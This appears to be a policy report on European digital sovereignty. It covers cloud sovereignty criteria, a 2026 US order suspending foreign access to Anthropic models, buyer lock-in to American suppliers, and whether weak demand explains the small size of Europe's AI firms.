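InfoQ (2025), a software trade publication, reported that Amazon had set up a separate European unit in response to demands for sovereignty. Such a unit can offer European data storage and staff, but it would still fail the industry test because its parent is in the United States. The Commission's criteria are less clear. A service under exclusive foreign control belongs at SEAL-1, but the guidance allows "separate entities" as a way to meet the legal requirements of SEAL-2. A wholly owned subsidiary could therefore fit either level, depending on whether it could keep running without its parent.

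S3NS is a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud. It offers Google's technology, which only EU companies operate. In the Commission's April 2026 cloud tender, an offer using S3NS reached SEAL-2, the minimum, while three offers with European technology reached SEAL-3, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). Under the guidance, if Google had to cut the connection, a SEAL-2 service would keep running but lose updates and security patches. A hospital could open its records the next morning, but after some months it would be relying on software with known security holes. EuroStack considers a licence that a foreign government can use as a weapon a reason to exclude a supplier. William Fry, by contrast, considers such joint ventures the realistic way for an American company to reach level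 3 of the proposed Act, one level below the top.

Nvidia's chips complicate both EuroStack's criteria and the Commission's. American export controls cover its most advanced products, so a literal reading of EuroStack's third condition would exclude any European cloud that needs them to deliver its service, including some of the initiative's own signatories. That is surely not the intention. Elsewhere in the same paper, a provider that depends on foreign hardware needs only an auditable strategy for reducing the risk, so a purchasing officer would have to guess which passage applies. The Commission is more candid in its guidance, where it concedes that SEAL-4 is "not today relevant" because Europe depends on foreign chips. But it still describes SEAL-3 services as immune from supply-chain disruption by non-EU parties. A ban on chip exports would leave the installed machines running, but it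 would stop a provider from expanding and eventually from replacing them.

Mistral, like many European AI companies, has American investors. EuroStack's test counts their votes, not their money, but the paper gives no figure for a "blocking minority". Just over a quarter of the votes can block major changes in a German public company, and just over a third in a French one. Venture investors also often negotiate vetoes over a sale or a new share issue, however small their stake. Strictly applied, the test could count against a start-up that accepted the growth capital on offer. The Commission's framework treats foreign financing as one factor among several. Neither approach singles out the most likely route for a foreign order, which is a branch abroad. A branch in the United States can bring the whole company within reach of American courts, whereas a shareholder with a tenth of the votes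 cannot hand over a customer's data. The proposed Act is better designed for this, because from level 2 a European parent would have to keep its non-EU subsidiaries effectively separate.

A host that downloads a Chinese model's weights can run it on its own machines, so no data has to go to China and the developer cannot take the model back. The service passes EuroStack's ownership step, which applies to the host. It may have trouble later, because buyers are supposed to be able to rebuild the software from inspected code, and nobody can rebuild a model's weights without the training data, which developers rarely publish. The Commission's guidance calls for EU-designed AI at SEAL-3. If the buyer counts AI as a critical service, a Chinese model would probably limit the whole offer to SEAL-2, the same level as S3NS. But Washington could stop S3NS's updates, whereas nobody can switch off the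 downloaded Chinese model. The risk is that its developer may have trained in flaws, such as slanted answers or a tendency to write insecure code, which a buyer can find by testing the model.

### When services have been cut off

Belfiore (2026), in *La moitié des entreprises européennes ne survivrait pas un jour*, reported a survey of 1,500 British, French and German companies in which 74% feared losing access to American cloud services, about as many as feared cyberattacks. Such fears are a poor measure of how likely companies are to lose access, and the known cases are few and quite different from one another.

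In 2010, under pressure from Washington, American payment companies suspended services to WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, so Europeans could not donate to it. In *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, Meyers (2026) cites this case and that of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, where American sanctions cut judges off from electronic payments and other services. The court's case is solid evidence that Washington will use such powers against individuals in an allied country, though its more famous part is disputed. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the chief prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account, and Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court. CEPA also published Caffarra's warning that the United States might use technology to extract concessions, for example over Greenland, but that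 is a fear about the future.

The clearest case came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend all foreigners' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

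The government apparently feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. Elly Rostoum of CEPA reports that the government acted after a warning from Amazon, an investor in and competitor of Anthropic. According to Rostoum, the government first eased the ban for Mythos, then lifted it for both models after several weeks.

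Commentators disagree about what to call the shutdown. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described it as the first time Washington had effectively used a kill switch on AI. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects that Europe was not the target, since the US government was worried about safety and used the only legal tool available, and Americans lost the models too. The public facts favour the IAPP reading of the motive. But the British government asked for an exemption and was refused, as the German broadcaster DW reported, and a European customer's system stops working whatever the motive. The legal route also remains open. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the government's legal authority plausible, though the facts were unclear.

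ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out in *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* that European ownership of the cloud would not have kept the models running. It argues that the model's developer had control, and that rules on cloud purchasing barely apply to model developers. A customer would have needed a second model ready to take over, preferably one whose weights it already held.

### Ownership rules or contingency plans

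Critics object that ownership tests exclude suppliers that pose little risk. EuroStack's first step would reject a Canadian or Japanese company just as it would a Russian one. ICLE would instead sort countries into allies and adversaries, and require the same technical safeguards of European and allied suppliers, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds and tested plans for switching suppliers. It adds that an EU label can also mislead, because front companies can register in the EU and member states differ in their relations with hostile governments. The law firm CMS calls ownership and jurisdiction "blunt" tools for managing these risks.

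In an earlier article for CEPA, Zach Meyers argued that some American companies had already done a good deal to protect Europeans. Microsoft promised to put its European data centres under a board of European nationals, to fight any shutdown order in court, and to arrange for local partners to take over its services. Meyers considered these promises robust protection. He would limit sovereignty requirements, if Europe needs them at all, to particularly sensitive uses.

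European cloud companies regard such arrangements as sovereignty washing, which means selling a service as European or sovereign while a non-European company keeps ultimate control. In March 2026 the chair of their trade association, CISPE, and 24 chief executives warned the Commission that its planned law could let the hyperscalers do this, according to Network World's *Cloud providers seek to shape European sovereignty legislation* (2026). Like EuroStack's signatories, they would gain from a stricter definition. Their point still holds where the parent writes the software, sends the updates and can withdraw both, because a local board's decisions cannot replace them.

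The Anthropic case weakens the part of Meyers's argument that relies on suppliers' promises to go to court. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied immediately, and such a promise does little for a hospital if the service stops before the court rules. The case also undermines ICLE's view that the distinction between allies and adversaries protects against shutdowns, since an ally issued the order and it affected other allies. It is weaker evidence against arrangements for handing a service over, because Anthropic had none in Europe to test.

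The proposed Act's third level is a compromise that could let suppliers from low-risk countries qualify without changing owners. Agence Europe reports that the Commission could recognise such a country if it accepts the country's data protection, the country's authorities cannot force a provider to interrupt its service, and the country gives EU cloud companies equivalent access to its public contracts. American companies would probably not qualify. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the proposal, has acknowledged that the highest levels will be very difficult for them while the CLOUD Act is in force.

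For less sensitive work, a buyer can check a supplier's contingency plan. It can ask whether the local partner already holds a current copy of the software, whether the partner's licence survives a foreign order, and whether the partner's staff have run the service on their own. The supplier can then disconnect the system from its American parent for a few weeks so the buyer can see what stops working.

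## Captured demand: why European buyers stay with American suppliers

European companies could supply hosting and office software today, but most orders go to American companies. The industry initiative blames captured demand, spending that stays with the current supplier because of switching costs, bundles or buying habits, even when a rival's offer would be good enough.

A company may buy nothing from European cloud providers for reasons other than being locked in. A chain of bakeries might keep its accounts on an old computer and hardly use the cloud. A games studio might compare the offers and pick Amazon because it has a tool that no European company sells. A locked-in insurer, by contrast, might pay Microsoft €2 million a year to run its claims system. A European provider would do the job equally well for €1.7 million, but the system relies on Microsoft's own database, and rebuilding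 it would cost €3 million. The insurer would need ten years to earn that back, so it stays with Microsoft.

Only the insurer's demand is captured, because it would choose the European provider if it were starting afresh. The bakeries spend little on technology, and the studio prefers the American product. Telling the insurer how good European services are would achieve nothing, since it already knows. Staying is also reasonable, because the €3 million would pay for months of programmers' work, which is a cost to the economy as well as to the insurer.

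Cloud spending in Europe has grown too fast since 2017 for low spending to explain why European providers' share of it has fallen. Spending is still low in some countries. Asterès (2022), a French economics consultancy, reported that only 29% of French companies with ten or more employees used the cloud, against 41% across the EU and 75% in Sweden and Finland.

### What the market figures measure

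The standard figures for the cloud market come from the American firm Synergy Research Group. Its *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that European providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has barely moved since. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, have 2% each. The figures cover rented machines, platforms and hosted private clouds, but not finished applications such as office software. Synergy has evidently revised them, since TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* gives an earlier version with the same trend, in which the share fell from 27% to 13%. In June 2026 a Commission draft still described the share as flat, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026).

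European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but their market share halved because the whole market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. At their old share of 29%, they would have earned about €8.5 billion more in 2024. Most of what they missed was new business, which is a problem for the captured-demand argument because switching costs explain why a company stays with Amazon but not why it chose Amazon in the first place.

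For software and cloud together, most people quote a single study. Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies that buy digital services, commissioned it from Asterès. The result, Asterès' *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), starts from interviews with the heads of IT at six large French companies and scales their answers up to the whole EU:

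| Step | Amount per year | How Asterès arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies' spending on cloud and software | €400 billion | 2.2% of turnover for large companies, half that rate for small ones, then from France to the EU by GDP |
| Part that goes to American companies | €330 billion | 83%, from the interviews |
| Part that creates value in the United States | €264 billion | 80% of the previous line, an estimate |

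Asterès checked the total against market research, which puts European spending between €300 billion and €550 billion. It had less to check the 83% against, and mainly noted that American companies dominate the lists of the world's largest suppliers. It considers the final 80% the least certain number. The study also leaves out public bodies and households. Six big French companies probably buy more from global suppliers than a small business elsewhere in Europe does, so the 83% is a fair indication for large companies but little more than a guess for everyone else.

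Asterès estimated that moving 5% of this spending to European suppliers at once would support 178,000 jobs in the EU. Moving 10% by 2030 would support 331,000, and moving 15% by 2035 would support 463,000, about 0.2% of EU employment. These totals include jobs at the cloud companies' own suppliers and jobs supported by their employees' spending. They do not account for the jobs the same people would otherwise have, or what buyers would pay to switch, so they overstate the net gain.

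### Two claims about 80%

Others have often repeated the Asterès figure without stating its limits. EuroStack stayed fairly close to it in its May 2025 letter, writing that over 80% of large European enterprises' cloud and software spending goes to American providers. At a hearing of the French Assemblée nationale, a witness called 83% the Americans' market share and likened it to a monopoly. An infographic by the Institut de l'Entreprise (2026), a French think tank, applies 80% to all European spending. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026), even Henri d'Agrain, who runs Cigref, mistakenly testified under oath that the €264 billion was 83% of European purchases. In the study, 83% corresponds to €330 billion. All these statements are based on the same six interviews, so they do not confirm one another.

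The claim that Europe *imports* 80% of its digital technology is older than the Asterès study. Draghi used it seven months earlier, in September 2024, and the European Commission wrote in 2023 that the EU relied on foreign countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. The figure combines things as different as chips, subscriptions and patents, so it is a rough description of dependence, not a share of spending.

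The Asterès figure of 83% does not measure imports either. If a company in Munich rents machines in Amazon's Frankfurt data centre, the whole bill counts towards it, although some of the money pays German engineers and electricity suppliers. The study's closest figure to an import share is 66%, or €264 billion out of €400 billion. Official trade statistics are no help, because American companies book so much of their business in Ireland. They show an EU surplus of $225 billion in computer services in 2022, of which Ireland accounted for $194 billion.

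### What holds customers in place

Bundles are the most familiar reason buyers stay. A company that buys Microsoft's office package for its documents and spreadsheets also gets video calls, file storage and a login system. If it prefers a European product for video calls, it pays for that on top and saves nothing on the package. D'Agrain estimated that about 70% of companies use Microsoft's package and nearly 20% use Google's. Caffarra and colleagues argue that most companies use only a fraction of the features. Suppliers have also begun to add AI tools to their packages and charge more. ActuIA's *Cigref* reports that in a later Asterès study for Cigref, half of the heads of IT could not measure any benefit from the bundled AI.

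Proprietary interfaces tie a customer's own software to one supplier. D'Agrain's main example was VMware, a program that lets one physical server do the work of several. All of Cigref's members used it when the American company Broadcom announced in 2022 that it would buy VMware. Broadcom raised prices sharply in 2024 and 2025. A large organisation needs three to five years to replace VMware and has to keep its services running in the meantime, so it renews the old contract on whatever terms Broadcom sets. The new system often does much the same as the old one.

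Public bodies face the same problem. The French administration that handles online tax returns avoids Microsoft's office package and the American cloud providers, but it still pays Oracle, an American database company, €8.5 million a year. An official told the Assemblée nationale that replacing Oracle's tools would be slow and expensive because they do so much. European suppliers can exploit captive customers too. D'Agrain said SAP's customers complain about similar treatment, so switching to a European supplier does not by itself free a buyer from lock-in.

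Fees for moving data out of a cloud can be minor for a customer who is leaving. If a company stores 500 terabytes with a provider that charges 8 cents a gigabyte, taking everything out costs €40,000, far less than rebuilding its software would. The fees matter more to a company that wants to keep most of its systems where they are and try a European provider for the rest, because it pays every time data crosses from one to the other. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans charges for leaving, but providers may still recover their costs from customers who use two clouds side by side.

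Start-ups often begin with free credits, which let them use a hyperscaler's computers without paying for a year or two. Caffarra and colleagues argue that by the time the credits run out, the start-up has built its product around the hyperscaler's tools. This is an advocate's account, and the credits are also valuable to a company with no income. European providers could offer credits too, but have much less money to give away.

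Many buyers rely on integrators, consultancies that choose, install and run systems for their clients. Caffarra and colleagues describe how the hyperscalers' partner programmes share revenue with integrators who bring them business. An integrator that moves a client to a European provider therefore loses income. Its staff have also usually trained on American systems, and D'Agrain said the same of companies' own employees. The American suppliers train people on a huge scale, and specialists in European platforms are much harder to find, although the technical differences are not fundamental. A company that uses two suppliers for similar work has to train its teams on both.

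Purchasing officials also have a personal reason to choose American suppliers. If a Microsoft service fails, colleagues will probably blame Microsoft, but if a service from a small company in Lyon fails, they will blame the IT director who chose it. Caffarra and Sohns, in *Tech Sovereignty needs demand*, add that a familiar vendor lowers this risk further by providing complete compliance documents and a single contract. They describe a loop in which each order for an American package helps the supplier improve it, and the wider gap then justifies the next order. But a single contract with clear responsibility also benefits the hospital or ministry that signs it, so that part of the preference is reasonable and would remain even if officials did not fear blame.

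Switching rates and prices are the best evidence that these mechanisms work. After a two-year investigation, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers change their cloud provider each year, and that data fees and technical differences make it harder to leave. Price increases suggest that customers aren't staying simply because they are content. In the second Asterès study, 54 heads of IT reported that costs had risen by an average of 8.7% a year over three years, and by as much as 51% when a contract came up for renewal, according to CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026). A product hardly changes when its contract is renewed, so a supplier that can raise the price by half at that point must expect the customer to have nowhere else to go.

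Cigref and CIO Platform, a Dutch association of IT buyers, have an interest in showing that their members pay too much. Their estimates of the total overcharge are also shaky. D'Agrain told the Assemblée nationale in April 2026 to expect €68 billion a year, but Cigref published a figure of €140 billion in May.

### The first-mover problem

A group of buyers may all want to leave and still stay put. Imagine 20 banks that use the same American cloud. Each would gain 5 (in millions of euros, say) by moving to a European one. A bank that moves alone pays 10, since it has to find the specialists, write the connecting software and discover the faults by itself. Every other bank that moves with it lowers its cost by 0.4, because they can share that work. If *n* banks move together, each one gains

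5 − [10 − 0.4 × (*n* − 1)] = 0.4 × (*n* − 1) − 5

| Banks that move | Cost for each | Net result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | −5.0 |
| 5 | 8.4 | −3.4 |
| 13 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| 14 | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| 20 | 2.4 | +2.6 |

If fewer than 14 of the 20 banks move, each bank that moves loses. If all 20 move, each gains 2.6, for a total of 52. But each bank is right to stay as long as it expects the others to stay, so the banks can remain stuck for years even though they agree that they would be better off if they all moved.

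A pledge would be enough to let the banks leave their American suppliers, without a subsidy or a legal obligation. Each bank could promise to move if at least 13 others sign too. Signing carries no risk, because the pledge has no effect until enough banks have joined, and a bank that stays out gets nothing. The industry initiative's proposal for buyers' alliances uses this logic.

Free riding is harder to solve. Suppose a bank can wait a year and copy the others. By then the first banks to move have found the faults, written the connecting software and trained the consultants, so the latecomer pays only 1. It also loses 0.5 because its benefits start a year later. Its net gain is 5 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, more than the 2.6 it would have made by moving with everyone else.

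The pledge no longer works well. If it takes effect with 14 signatures, the 14 banks that sign gain 0.2 each and the six that wait gain 3.5 each, so every bank would rather be one of the six. To fix this, the pool would have to make latecomers pay for what it had learned, or someone else would have to reward the banks that sign first.

Caffarra and colleagues mention free riding in a footnote, but they treat it as part of the first-mover problem and propose pooling for both. They also suggest starting with non-binding commitments, which can show banks that others are willing to move but cannot stop a bank from waiting. EuroStack's preference for open-source software makes waiting even more attractive, because anyone may copy the connecting software that the first movers publish.

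The example also depends on the gain of 5, which is the hardest number to estimate in practice. If each bank gained only 2 by moving, it would lose 0.4 even when all 20 moved together, so coordination would not help. D'Agrain thinks many companies are in that position. He told the Assemblée nationale that a company will not leave a working system unless the move improves its security, productivity or competitiveness. He described a French company that earns more than half its revenue in the United States, partly from federal agencies. That company practically has to use Microsoft to do business.

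### Intentions and orders

Surveys suggest that many companies are worried but unprepared. Caffarra and colleagues cite one of companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland by the German research firm Lünendonk & Hossenfelder, in which 83% thought it realistic that a cloud provider might cut them off and 57% had a strategy for leaving. So at least 26% thought a cutoff was realistic but had no exit strategy. Companies with a strategy may not be much safer, because they may never have tested it.

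Other surveys in the same paper suggest a large shift is coming. Gartner found that 61% of heads of IT in Western Europe expect geopolitics to make them rely more on local cloud providers, and BearingPoint found that 84% of European organisations use or plan to use a sovereign cloud. Both companies sell advice on such decisions. A "sovereign cloud" may well run on licensed American software, so an organisation can count towards the 84% without buying anything from a European software maker.

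Orders have begun to move to European suppliers, from a low base. Nextcloud reports that demand for its software has grown fivefold since Donald Trump's second term began, and T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT services company, reports that demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025, according to Le Monde Informatique. The companies chose which figures to report, and "demand" can include enquiries that never become contracts. The four sovereign cloud contracts that the Commission awarded in April 2026 are worth up to €180 million over six years, which averages up to €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of the 2024 market.

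France's Health Data Hub, which gathers medical records for research, had used Microsoft's cloud. In 2026 it chose the French provider Scaleway after a tender, according to a witness at the Assemblée nationale. A public body with sensitive data and a complicated system can evidently find a European supplier when it puts the work out to tender again.

### Do buyers simply prefer the better product?

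Radic (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty*, argues that Europe depends on American technology because it has not produced credible substitutes. In this view, the buyers are like the games studio rather than the insurer, and steering them elsewhere would give them something worse. Synergy analyst John Dinsdale suggests the gap should persist because American cloud companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter. By Synergy's figures, all European providers together earned only about €9 billion in all of 2024.

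Some people who want more European suppliers partly agree. D'Agrain said that OVHcloud, Scaleway and StackIT, the cloud company of Schwarz Group, now offer services at scale but cannot yet match the range of American providers. A EuroStack member told the Assemblée nationale that Europe has no shortage of skill or products, but that its companies are too small and do not meet buyers' expectations. Buyers would find that hard to distinguish from an inferior offer. Caffarra and Sohns accept that convenience drives many decisions, but they argue that European suppliers lack convenient packages because they lack committed buyers.

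Customers also move between American suppliers, or at least place new work with different ones. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Google's worldwide share rose by three percentage points in a year while Amazon's fell by three, and that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time. Lock-in to Amazon or Microsoft does not stop a customer from choosing a supplier outside the United States. If newcomers can win business quickly, European providers' flat share needs another explanation, such as a narrower range of services or too little capital. But these figures are worldwide, and Google may have gained share by selling more to its existing customers instead of taking Amazon's.

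Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 67% of the cloud market worldwide (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*), compared with 70% in Europe. The worldwide total includes China, where they sell little, so their share outside China must be higher. Europe's dependence is therefore fairly ordinary, and habits peculiar to European officials probably explain little of it. Bundles and proprietary interfaces could explain a good deal, because they work the same way everywhere.

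Captured demand is thus a good explanation for existing systems, where few customers switch and suppliers can raise prices steeply. It is a weaker explanation for new purchases, which have made up most of the market's growth. Several kinds of evidence could show more precisely how much each reading explains:

- New companies: a start-up has no old system to rebuild. If start-ups without free credits choose American clouds as often as those with credits, the credits are not what captures them.
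- Basic hosting: European and American machines for rent are close substitutes. If buyers choose on quality, American companies should have a much smaller share here than in platforms, where their range is wider. Synergy's headline shares combine the two.
- Repeat tenders: public buyers could publish the scores and prices of losing bids. If European bidders often match the winner on quality and price but lose on references or company size, habit is doing much of the work.
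- Completed moves: organisations such as the Health Data Hub could report what moving cost, what stopped working and whether staff were satisfied a year later.

The Data Act's ban on charges for switching cloud provider will provide another test from January 2027. If the charges were holding many customers back, some of them should move over the following years. Where they go will matter as much as how many leave, since a customer who moves from Amazon to Google brings no business to a European supplier.

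## The argument that AI firms lack customers rather than research

Captured demand explains new spending least well, and most spending on AI is new. Hardly any European company had AI tools before 2023, so few are stuck with old ones in the way an insurer can be stuck with an old claims system for years. Some of the old lock-in carries over, because AI assistants often come with an American office package that the customer already pays for. But a bank choosing a model for its call centre today starts mostly afresh, and the industry initiative has to explain why it so rarely picks a European one.

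### How the diagnosis changed

In January 2025 Berjon and colleagues blamed Europe's late start mainly on its failure to create a true single market, rather than on a lack of customers. They next blamed scarce capital for start-ups and large companies, such as carmakers, that used state aid to defend their position in declining industries. They also criticised the EU's research programmes, in which projects could win early-stage funding without showing that anyone would buy the result, and so produced demonstrations but few products. They wanted a duty to buy European, but mainly to support the business case for new investment.

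Some of their urgency came from a bad forecast, in which they extended the fall in European cloud providers' market share since 2017 in a straight line and warned of extinction within three to five years. By Synergy's figures, the share had already stopped falling in 2022.

Two months later EuroStack listed suppressed local demand as one of four problems. By March 2026 suppressed demand had become the main one. Caffarra and colleagues wrote that Europe should ask how to reorganise the demand it already has, and that asking how much new money a European stack would need had been "the wrong question".

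Fragmentation and scarce capital were still problems after those 14 months, but the politics had changed. European buyers had come to fear American pressure, and the €300 billion estimate had made it awkward to ask for money. Governments short of cash also find it easier to accept that firms lack customers, because they can respond with money they already spend. The diagnosis could still be right, but the new ranking of causes did not come from new evidence. That ranking has since softened, and in August 2026 EuroStack's *Again, and Again* blamed "demand friction and lack of finance" together for holding founders back.

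Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. European AI research is good enough to produce things that customers could use.
2. The companies that grow out of it nevertheless stay small, move abroad or sell themselves to foreign buyers.
3. The main reason is that European companies and governments buy too little from them.
4. More orders would lead them and their investors to spend more and make better products.

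The conclusion that Europe should redirect its purchases needs all four.

### Whether the research is good enough

European AI research is strong by academic measures. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index found that European papers received about a fifth of all citations to AI publications in 2023, more than American papers did, although American institutions produced the most papers among the 100 most cited. It also counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European. In *Moving Europe from Innovation PUSH to Innovation PULL*, an essay from the Swedish Institute of Technology, Lygonis concludes that Europe has the ideas, talent and technical ability but lacks "intentional demand".

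Europe looks much weaker in company research. Bria and colleagues report that European firms account for 7% of the world's research spending on software and the internet. This low share could itself result from a lack of customers, because a company without sales has little to spend on research. But training a large AI model is mostly company research, so the figure is still relevant to whether Europe can make AI products as well as publish papers.

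A group of economists including Clemens Fuest and Jean Tirole instead attributes the problem to a "middle-technology trap". They argue that European companies do plenty of research, but in mature industries such as cars, where each additional euro brings smaller improvements. Europe's three biggest corporate research spenders have been mostly carmakers for twenty years, while in the United States software companies have replaced carmakers and drug companies at the top. If this is right, the problem is what European companies choose to research, and orders for a few AI start-ups would change that only slowly.

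The industry initiative's January 2025 pitch treated these mid-technology companies as part of the problem, but its March 2026 paper treats them as the most promising customers. Manufacturers, chemical companies and energy operators hold years of sensor data, process logs and maintenance records. Caffarra and colleagues expect the future of AI to lie in specialised models trained on such data, and say the owners lack a way to use it without giving up control. Both views could be right, since a carmaker can be slow to invent software and still be an excellent first customer for it. However, EuroStack complains that Europe's large industrial companies have so far been reluctant to be first customers.

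For general-purpose models, the distance to the leaders is easier to measure. Mistral launched Large 4 on 6 October 2026. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, and Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Large 4 scored 38 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general ability (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). That was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, but open Chinese models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026).

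On 27 October Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Mistral Large 4 dropped from 38 to 25, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote from a report by the French trade publication ActuIA. Eleven other models with published or promised weights also lost between 12 and 16 points. One likely reason is that developers had tuned their models to questions resembling the public ones. Artificial Analysis also replaced several older tests with newer versions, and harder questions lower weaker models' scores more. The gap between the best closed model and the best model with published weights grew from 12 points to 26.

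Large 4 scored 25 against 58, but how much less useful that makes it depends on the task. A bank that wants to sort incoming letters may find that both models do it almost perfectly, and would then choose on price and control. A software company that wants an AI agent to finish a day's programming unsupervised will quickly notice the difference. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026), judged that the model could not rival those of Anthropic and OpenAI but came close to the big Chinese ones, and named its running cost as its main weakness. That cost matters to buyers of routine work, who would otherwise be the model's natural customers.

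Mistral seems to know which buyers it can win. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that the company calls Large 4 the best open model built in the West. Mistral is pitching it to businesses afraid of losing access to closed AI, so it is selling them control at least as much as quality.

Caffarra (2026) concedes most of this in *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe*. Caffarra writes that Europe cannot at present create a laboratory to match the top three American ones, and that most of the value will go to whoever owns the computing power and the core models. That leaves Europe a chance in smaller specialised models and in designs that depart from today's language models. The European Commission has moved in the same direction. Its envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, argued that Europe should focus less on competing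 at the frontier and more on using AI in its industries, and Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea in September 2026, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*. Snabe also chairs Siemens, which sells industrial software, so he has a commercial interest in this advice.

European AI research is good enough for translation, document handling and models that a factory trains on its own data, but not for the most capable agents. How much this matters depends on what share of customers end up wanting those agents, and that share is currently growing.

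### Companies that stay small, leave or sell

The evidence that European technology companies stay small is very strong. *Breaking Barriers, Boosting Growth*, by Guinea, Sharma and colleagues, cites a Wall Street Journal count of companies created from scratch over the past 50 years that are worth over $10 billion. The United States has 241 and Europe has 14. American stock markets value companies more generously, which inflates the gap, but that cannot alone explain a ratio of 17 to 1.

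Many promising European companies also move abroad. Draghi's report counted 147 "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021. Forty had moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. American companies have bought others, most famously DeepMind, which Google acquired. In 2024 the American chipmaker AMD paid about $665 million for Silo AI, a Finnish laboratory that had trained open language models for European languages.

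The newest AI companies fit the premise less well. Two European ones passed, within five years of their founding, a mark that 14 European companies had reached in fifty years. Investors valued Mistral, then three years old, at more than €21 billion in September 2026, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Helsing, a Munich company that makes AI software and drones for armed forces, reached about €12 billion in 2025, four years after it was founded. These are private valuations and could fall, and the leading American laboratories are worth hundreds of billions.

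It is hard to tell from the numbers why companies leave, because founders who move to California find more customers, more investors, more experienced managers and a better chance of a stock market listing all at once. Lygonis argues that companies stay small, sell early or go abroad because "the market never truly showed up", and gives the example of Berget AI, a Swedish company that rents out computing power for AI and needs European customers willing to go beyond trials. This example makes the claim plausible, but supporting it as a general rule would require asking the forty companies that moved why they went.

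### Whether home orders are the missing piece

The share of EU businesses with ten or more employees that use AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to the EU's official portal data.europa.eu. Adoption varies widely by country. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives 42% for Denmark, 8.4% for Poland and 5.2% for Romania.

National figures for 2026 are higher again. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the share of German companies using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that the Finnish share rose by 17 percentage points to 55%, and reached 83% among companies with at least 100 employees. The figure of one in five for Europe as a whole is probably out of date.

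A company can count as an AI user while spending little on it, for example if one department transcribes its meetings. In 2025 the most common use was analysing written text, at 11.8% of companies, and 8.8% used AI to generate text or speech. A Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized companies in October 2026 found that 42% used AI or related management software, a broader category. Most of them described their use as limited and experimental, and high costs and a shortage of skills kept them from expanding it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Those obstacles would limit orders to French suppliers as much as to American ones.

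Guinea and colleagues cite an estimate that European companies trail American ones in AI use by 25 percentage points. They also compare the EU's 2024 rate of 13.5% with 59% for India. That comparison is suspect because the Indian figure almost certainly comes from a survey of large companies, while the European one includes firms with a dozen employees. The transatlantic gap may be real, but comparisons like this cannot establish its size.

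For EuroStack, demand is weak when too few orders reach European suppliers. Figures on total AI use don't show this, because statistics offices do not record whom the users pay. A Finnish law firm that uses ChatGPT and one that uses Mistral's assistant are counted the same way. Lygonis thinks firms like the first are the norm, which is probably right. But AI use in Germany grew by 11 percentage points in a year, and growth like that gives European suppliers plenty of companies that have not yet chosen a supplier, so low total use can't be what keeps them small.

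The best evidence for the premise is Mistral's growth when European buyers became nervous. The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* reports that the company's annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) rose from $20 million to more than $400 million in the year to February 2026. About 60% came from Europe. Customers included ASML, TotalEnergies and the governments of France, Germany, Luxembourg, Greece and Estonia. TIME (2026) also reports a framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure. In August 2026 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO adopted the models and named European technological sovereignty as one of its reasons.

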